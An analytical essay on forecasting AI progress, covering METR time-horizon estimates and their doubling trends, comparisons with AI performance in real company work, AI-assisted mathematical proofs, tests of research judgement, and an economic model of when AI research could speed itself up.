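METR next fits a curve to the results, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The formulas in a technical note from METR (2026) amount to:

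odds of success = (h ÷ t)<sup>β</sup>

Here t is the time a person takes, and h and β are chosen so that the curve best fits that AI's results. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, so h is the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours. If β is 1, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and it succeeds at 20% of eight-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer but is lower on tasks under two hours, so its 80% horizon is only 7.5 minutes. Two AIs with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

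METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length made some of them much harder for it.

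### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought growth might have sped up in 2024. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

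| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period barely moved, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. The recent trend became steeper because GPT-4's horizon fell by anywhere from a third to at least half, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models had not changed, so part of the measured speed of progress depends on which tasks METR uses.

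By May 2026 the revised set was also too easy for the best models, and METR warned that estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published a larger update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and tests of research judgement, on which AI did worse. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the main results: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

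A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already reported the tenfold rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Its author thought that companies had gained a great deal by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward, and that they could not keep expanding it as fast once it used a sizeable share of their computing power. The slowdown had not appeared by November, though the predicted period runs to the end of 2027.

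The faster growth may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures of AI progress and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and companies can easily apply reinforcement learning.

### Extending the trend

Suppose the best AI had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, in November 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, counts 2,000 hours in a working year. That is 50 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 5.6 times to reach it.

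| 50% horizon | Date if it doubles every 7 months | Date if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| One working year | Early 2030 | Mid-2028 |
| Ten working years | Early 2032 | Mid-2029 |

If the faster trend continued to mid-2028, AI would complete about half of the self-contained software projects that take a skilled person a year. This would be strong evidence that AI could automate much of the engineering in AI research, because much of that work consists of writing and running software. It would provide little evidence about work in hospitals, courtrooms or biology laboratories, where METR expects the length of tasks AI can complete to be very different.

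A one-year horizon also wouldn't amount to superintelligence, even in software. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a superintelligence has to do far better than such a person. An AI that finished a year-long project in a week would be much faster than a person, but the horizon doesn't measure the AI's speed. To get from a one-year horizon to superintelligence, forecasters need a further argument, usually that AI would by then be improving itself.

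The table also assumes that growth stays exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, found that four differently shaped curves fit METR's data equally well. AI would reach a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 with steady exponential growth, or between mid-2028 and early 2032 with a curve that bends upwards. Forecasters therefore still have to assume the shape of the curve, which Lifland and titotal argued over.

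### Too few long tasks

METR's estimates have become less certain as AI has improved. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at about 5.3 hours, with a 95% interval from about 2.8 to 12.2 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains why her January forecasts of AI's software skills in 2026 already seemed much too conservative to her. She reports that METR's estimate for the next model, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference equal to over a year of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

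The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. When an AI succeeds at nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much more the AI could do. Long tasks are expensive to time because METR has to pay several professionals for days of work that may end in failure. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

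The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the human times in several ways to see how much errors in them matter. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error of that size would move the dates in the table by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one, so the growth rate matters more than the starting point. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could distort the doubling time too.

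The human times may be too short or too long. METR pays a bonus for the fastest time, which pushes the times down, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out. But the people it hires are new to each project and need longer than someone who works on it every day. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem, in the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. In METR's data, difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts some doubt on the growth between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and the models of early 2025, at about an hour. It can't explain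 the growth since then, which was in longer tasks, where difficulty does rise with length.

The tasks also differ from ordinary work, and better statistics can't fix that. METR scores each task on sixteen kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or a changing environment. The average score is 3.2 out of 16, and no task scores above 8. METR has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when a program marks it.

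### Naam's comparison with real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that this difference makes forecasts based on METR's tests badly misleading. He thinks that researchers choose clear-cut tasks because they need to score them automatically, and that companies' records of real work now provide better evidence.

His main source is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how the company's researchers use coding agents, published on 18 November. It drew on tasks that employees had given to the agents rather than on a fixed test. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of the research tasks that take two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Success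 depended heavily on the kind of task, as it did for GPT-5 in METR's tests.

Naam takes his second set of figures from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google describes the model's abilities and risks. These figures also concern work inside the company. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI has begun to automate parts of it.

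Naam compares horizons at 80% success. He estimates each recent model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines several benchmarks, and divides it by the horizon in the company's own work. For the best AI of 1 September 2026, the estimated METR horizon is 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons at work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

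| Test or forecast horizon at 80% success | Ratio to OpenAI's work | Ratio to Google's work |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the index, same model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Predicted from the index, best AI of 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The first row is the fairest comparison of tests with work. If both of OpenAI's index-based ratios use the same 12 minutes, the index predicts about 6.6 hours for the model that OpenAI's staff were using. The jump from 33 to 133 then comes entirely from comparing that model's work with a stronger model's test performance. The ratio of 133 is a fair argument against reading the frontier horizon as a description of daily work, but it exaggerates how much ability AI loses outside the tests.

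The twelve-minute figure can be consistent with what OpenAI had announced two months before, although the two also seem to conflict at first. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An AI that completes some tasks of several days may still fail at more than a fifth of those that take half an hour.

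### Three objections

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. The conversion does extend into a range where METR considered its own horizons unreliable, so 26.7 hours is a rough figure.

We can check this without the index. In early 2025 the best model's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the same were true of a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be 10 hours, which is 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. A different method changes the ratio, but the gap is still large.

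The reanalysis that tried four growth curves would reduce the gap much more. According to that reanalysis, METR overstates horizons at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A correction that large would cut Naam's figure of 33 to about 3. But Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon by average success over all tasks of a given length, and a curve that fits this average well already accounts for that variation. The tenfold correction is therefore doubtful, though METR's 80% horizons may still be too long.

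Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in Naam's data. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with themselves. It could mean that AI does better in real work at Anthropic, but the company would need to be about 18 months ahead to make up a factor of 33 at the current rate of progress. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

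The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Employees sometimes ask for things nobody could do, for example because a file is missing or the request rests on a mistaken idea. METR removes faulty tasks from its tests when it finds them, and for most of the rest it has seen at least one person succeed.

A modest share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible at every length, and that β is 1 for the others. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an AI must complete 80 of every 85 possible ones, so its odds of success on those must be 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Its 80% horizon is then h/16 instead of h/4, although the AI is no less able. If a fifth or more of the tasks were impossible, no AI could reach 80% at any length.

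The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, falling by only 30% with the same 15% of impossible tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's update gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of a working week, almost twenty times as long. Impossible tasks might explain a good part of Naam's ratios, but nearly all of the gap between these two horizons must come from other differences between the tests and the work, or from differences between the models.

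### Whether the two figures measure the same thing

METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete when someone has written full instructions, supplied everything the AI needs and decided in advance what counts as success. OpenAI's study measures how often agents finish what busy researchers ask of them, which also depends on how clearly the researchers explain themselves and how much the agents know about the project. A new employee with excellent technical skills would also do worse on OpenAI's measure than on METR's.

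Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. They may keep the easiest ones, which take less time to do than to explain, and hand over work they expect to be difficult. An agent that does most of a task but needs one correction has failed to finish without help, although it may have saved hours.

Naam is therefore wrong to call METR's charts "wrong" if he means that they misreport what they measure, and METR itself has warned against using them to judge whether AI can do whole jobs. But he is right about the forecasts based on them. Anyone who extends METR's trend and concludes that AI will soon carry out a year of AI research by itself assumes that success on tidy tasks carries over to untidy ones. The data from OpenAI show that much of it doesn't yet, and self-improving AI depends mainly on the untidy work.

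How much this delays superintelligence depends on how fast horizons at work grow. If they double as fast as horizons in tests, a 33-fold gap means a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2030 would then expect it in 2031 or 2032. If horizons at work grow much more slowly, the gap keeps widening and test results become a poor guide to when superintelligence might arrive.

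Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon at work rose far less between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. At a doubling every 3.6 months, it should have slightly more than doubled. This is his most important finding, but it covers only four months, and the tasks were changing during that time. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work and succeeding more often. If researchers respond to a better agent by giving it harder tasks of the same length, its measured horizon can stay the same even though its ability has improved.

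The difference in growth matters more than the low starting point. A working year is 10,000 times as long as 12 minutes, or a little over 13 doublings. Starting from Naam's figure, an AI would complete year-long projects in real work at 80% success after four years if its horizon doubled every 3.6 months, after almost eight years if it doubled every seven months, and after 13 years if it doubled every year. Telling these growth rates apart would require OpenAI to keep publishing the figure for another year or two, preferably for a fixed mix of tasks.

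## Mathematical proofs and tests of research judgement

In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and in one case for more than 160 years. AI does best at work that is easy to check, and mathematics is an extreme example because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it. A superintelligence would also have to excel at work that is much harder to check, such as deciding which research is worth doing. So far AI has done less well on most tests of such work.

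### Three results and what people contributed

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points on a square grid give almost 2n pairs, and cleverer grids give somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that as n grows, the number of pairs eventually falls below n<sup>1.01</sup>, and below n raised to any other fixed power greater than 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for at least one such power, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with more pairs. The model found the argument, though people had supplied the question. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

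In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. People chose the problems but gave very little help. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

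A person contributed far more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from the standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on it with Claude, describes their collaboration in a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to try them. Claude then worked out much of the rest, including a crucial suggestion about how many times to repeat one construction. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs 41 days, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to a proof of a more general version on 16 November.

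The most famous of the three results is therefore the one where a person did the most to choose the direction. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found the same route alone.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge wrote it in the language of Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that this is far stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing, but experts must still confirm that the statement proved in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. The organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof a day after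 the announcement, saying they had "full confidence" in it, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

### How automatic checking helps

Automatic checking helps first in training, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a model's many attempts at a problem. A program such as Lean can easily supply millions of scores, and a model can't get a good one just by sounding convincing. When people or other AIs do the scoring, a model may learn to please them instead of being right. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes about choosing a new research direction.

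After training, a proof checker lets developers search through many attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries, independently of its other attempts. In 500 attempts it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will identify any correct proof. Without a checker, someone who chose one of the 500 attempts at random would have only a 1% chance of choosing a correct one.

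An unreliable checker loses much of this advantage. Suppose a model makes 4,000 attempts, of which 372 are good, roughly the success rate in OpenAI's October release. A judge accepts all the good attempts, but also some of the bad ones:

| Share of bad attempts the judge accepts | Share of accepted attempts that are good |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 34% |

A judge who rejected 80% of bad research proposals would be doing quite well, yet about two-thirds of the proposals the judge accepted would be bad. AI can produce superhuman mathematics while failing at most of the problems it tries, because its failed attempts can be discarded. A hospital that used an AI with the same failure rate to plan treatments would have no comparable way to discard its mistakes.

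### What the Riemann proof is evidence of

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the proof matters well beyond mathematics. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. After earlier results, one could still reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

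The result was a surprise. In July the forecasting site Metaculus projected a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it still projected 2035, though Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. When someone asked Claude itself how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a model can be much better at proving theorems than at judging whether research will succeed.

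The surprise alone is little evidence of superintelligence, because a system trained on enormous numbers of checked proofs could prove the Riemann hypothesis even if its mathematical ability didn't carry over to other work. The proof is strong evidence that AI can improve very fast where answers can be checked, but much weaker evidence about other fields. Yudkowsky's own prediction covers only what can be tested.

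### METR's judgement tasks

METR has found the same unevenness within AI research. In June, METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR (2026) found a later version, Mythos 5.2, substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, largely because it did well in a restricted form of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

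The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that a program can't score. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a collection of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026).

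But AI is getting better at designing tests. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, says METR rated some recent models, including Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at this, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is compatible with finding none of the designs useful, if a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running, but it means the score of zero hides some progress.

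### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that newer models did no better in a November rerun. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

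With only 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five percentage points. A model that guessed would match at least 55 of the 92 labels (60%) about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often. The rerun therefore does not show that judgement is getting worse. The test does show that the models scored well below people, and it gives no sign that the improvements in mathematics and programming had closed the gap.

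In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) separated choosing a research question from designing a study to answer it. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts and was given summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder as examples of good taste. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without being told which were which.

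The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have produced better designs than his published ones. Many of his papers are decades old, so the models could draw on methods he didn't have, but the improvement over earlier models is still large.

The models' questions were less impressive, and graders thought that answering them would usually teach us less about politics than answering Snyder's. But the human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better, so Hall and Myers can't tell whether the models lack a skill or political science has no common standard for a good question. If there is no standard, developers have nothing to train a model towards, but critics also have little basis for saying that AI falls short. A research design is easier to judge than the importance of a question,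 because there are accepted rules for separating cause from coincidence.

### Everyday work at Epoch AI

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, with an average of 65%. In an earlier attempt by Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, AI had failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

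In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model's index score can be a poor guide to how well it does a particular job.

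On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the main findings and preferred their own output to better human work. This last fault makes the others harder to fix, because a model that doesn't recognize better work can't filter its own attempts the way Lean filters proofs.

Epoch's result falls short of showing that AI can't do the work. The best average rose from 65% to 82% in about three weeks, if the two rounds are comparable. An AI can also be very useful without meeting an employer's full standard. And Epoch is a small organization with its own idea of good research, and other employers might grade the same work differently.

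### Reliability on easy questions

Some failures have little to do with taste. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. They built these from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure models at their best, which hides their worst performance.

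A stricter requirement necessarily lowers a score. A model that made independent errors 3% of the time would get all five tries right in 86% of cases. But such errors matter in long projects: a project with 50 steps, each 97% reliable, would succeed only 22% of the time if nobody corrected any mistakes.

Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. The exam is therefore weak evidence about research judgement. It does show that a task can be hard for AI even when it has a definite answer, since a program could mark all of these questions.

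### Choosing experiments better than experts

AI has already surpassed experts at one kind of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set models and people eight open-ended tasks in AI research. They designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. On each task, *TasteVal* compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, so it needed about 43% as much for the same result.

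This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best AI would have been only about 0.3 times as efficient as those experts roughly nine months before Opus 5.5, so it went from well behind them to well ahead in less than a year.

TasteVal tests whether a model can use the result of each experiment to choose the next one, while TASTE tests whether it can judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. Researchers need both skills, but choosing a research programme, which may take years to produce results, depends more on the one TASTE measures. Hall and Myers also call AI research a much cleaner field than the study of politics.

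### Whether judgement will catch up

People who expect superintelligence soon can read these results as evidence of a delay. AI used to be bad at programming and mathematics too, and it's now improving at designing political studies, planning experiments and writing tests of other AIs. Some of the skills are probably the same, because being able to find the flaw in a proof helps in finding the flaw in a study. People develop good judgement from a modest number of clear successes and failures, so in principle a learner doesn't need millions of marked examples. Where feedback is missing, AI can sometimes create it by running the experiment.

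Sceptics can reply that AI improved fastest where developers could easily tell good work from bad, which they can't do for most work. A hospital manager who reorganizes a ward may wait years to see the effects, and never learns what would have happened otherwise. On this view, getting better at mathematics does little to improve AI at such work, and developers have to collect slow and expensive feedback in one field after another. Progress might then be slow and uneven, as Williams expects.

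The evidence fits neither account perfectly. If judgement were simply lagging, the newer models should have improved on TASTE, though that test is too small to rule out a modest gain. If progress depended entirely on work being easy to mark, the improvement in political research designs would be hard to explain, unless those designs resemble work that developers already train models on. We also lack good long-term records. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks, and Epoch AI says that its study of accelerating progress needed more tests from outside programming and mathematics.

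The sceptical account is compatible with an intelligence explosion within AI research, where a program can measure how fast a model trains or how well it writes code. It mainly supports Tadepalli's doubt that an AI which excels at AI research would quickly surpass experts in other fields.

### Results that would settle it

The most direct test would compare two copies of the same model, one given extra reinforcement learning only on mathematics and programming. If that copy also became much better at choosing research questions, ability would be carrying over from those subjects. If it improved only at mathematics and programming, the sceptics would have a strong case. Comparing released models can't show this, because developers change many parts of training at once.

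A larger test of research proposals would also help, particularly if it used results instead of experts' opinions. Models and experts could each predict which of several hundred studies would succeed, and researchers would then carry out all of them. This would be expensive, but it could show whether AI predicts better than the experts, whereas outscoring experts means little when their own labels are the standard. Even a test based on labels would need about 2,400 pairs, instead of 92, to reduce the typical error to one percentage point.

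The two accounts also lead to different predictions for the next few years. If judgement is only delayed, new models should match and then surpass experts at choosing studies in fields where answers come slowly, such as medicine and politics, without training specific to each field. If feedback is the limit, AI's time horizons on checkable tasks should keep growing quickly while its scores on fixed tests of judgement rise slowly, except where developers have found a cheap way to mark the work. One or two generations of models may not be enough to tell which account is right. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

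## When AI research would speed itself up

AI is getting better at writing research code and choosing experiments. This again raises the question of whether better AI would make further improvements come faster and faster, which Good and Bostrom did not measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to quantify this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. All nine authors are economists, and two work at METR. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stop growing.

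For AI research to keep accelerating itself, each improvement in AI has to add enough research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI could speed up research without meeting this condition. For example, a tool that made every researcher four times as productive would give progress a large one-time boost.

### From the growth of ideas to a feedback loop

Economists describe such effects with an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If the elasticity of a harvest to fertilizer is 0.5, 1% more fertilizer gives about 0.5% more grain, and doubling the fertilizer multiplies the harvest by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.4.

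The model starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. Applied to AI, it becomes:

yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency = constant × (research effort)<sup>λ</sup> × (algorithmic efficiency)<sup>φ</sup>

Algorithmic efficiency has risen about 700-fold since 2019, judging by the training needed to match GPT-2.

The exponent λ measures how strongly new progress responds to research effort, and φ measures how strongly it responds to past progress. Suppose research effort stays constant while algorithmic efficiency doubles. If φ is 0.5, the yearly gain in efficiency becomes about 1.4 times as large, but efficiency itself has doubled, so the growth rate falls by about 29%. If φ is 1, the growth rate stays the same. Growth speeds up without added effort only if φ is above 1. Bloom and his co-authors found that φ is well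 below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

AI adds another route. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and his co-authors call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along it, since each link passes on a fraction or a multiple of the change it receives. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the yearly gain by more than 1% through both routes together:

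φ + (λ × *a* × *c*) > 1

Here *a* is the elasticity of research effort to AI ability, and *c* is the elasticity of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency. If φ is below 1, we can subtract it from both sides and divide by 1 − φ:

λ ÷ (1 − φ) × *a* × *c* > 1

The quantity λ ÷ (1 − φ) is the return to research. In words, the condition is:

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

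The return to research can be estimated without measuring λ and φ separately. If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals 1 − φ times the growth rate of efficiency. The return to research, λ/(1 − φ), is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

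### Fifteen per cent for each index point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return to research 1. At that value, efficiency keeps growing at the same rate only if research effort doubles whenever efficiency does.

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, a model trained with twice the compute scores about 4.5 points higher. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the relevant figure is the gain from multiplying compute by e (about 2.72), which is 6.5 points. They assume that an improvement in algorithms raises the score as much as an equal increase in compute would.

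With these values, the condition becomes 1 × *a* × 6.5 > 1, so *a*, the response of research effort, must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154, or about 15% more research effort for each index point. (Strictly, 0.154 is a continuous rate, which compounds to about 17% per point.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

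There is almost no direct evidence of how large the response is, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Studies at the time had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. If there was no uplift at first, this is an increase of about 9% per point, compounded.

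The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. It would have to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index, which raises research effort by 48%, less than the 100% needed.

A loop of 0.56 would still matter a great deal, because the numbers of chips and staff are still growing. Each gain in efficiency leads to another 56% as large, which leads to another 56% as large as that, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. On these figures, AI's help would eventually more than double the rate at which algorithms improve, as long as both kept growing. The result is therefore evidence against runaway progress on a fixed number of chips, but not against much faster progress than today's.

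### How far the answer depends on guesses

Employees self-reported the fourfold uplift, and Cunningham and his co-authors think it is very likely too high. The survey was published with Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead is for a different model, Opus 4.8. If the correct lead were 9 points, the same uplift would reach the threshold.

The 9% figure is also too high because the survey covered only how much more people get done, and research effort includes the computers that run experiments as well. By one estimate, salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight in research, quadrupling it multiplies total effort by only 4<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.6.

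The strength of the loop changes as follows when one input changes and the others stay as above:

| Change | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold | 0.21 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows twofold a year instead of threefold | 0.89 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 0.38 |
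| Uplift is twofold instead of fourfold | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift applies only to labour, a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Better algorithms raise ability half as much as assumed | 0.28 |

The 1.5-fold and tenfold rates are both published estimates. The 1.5-fold estimate covers only the first, most expensive stage of training at small scale, while the tenfold estimate covers everything developers do to improve a model. At tenfold growth the loop exceeds 1, even though AI's contribution to research is unchanged. But if research effort had been growing 3.7-fold a year instead of threefold, the loop would be back at 1. Using the higher estimate for algorithms without also updating the growth of effort will therefore overstate the return to research.

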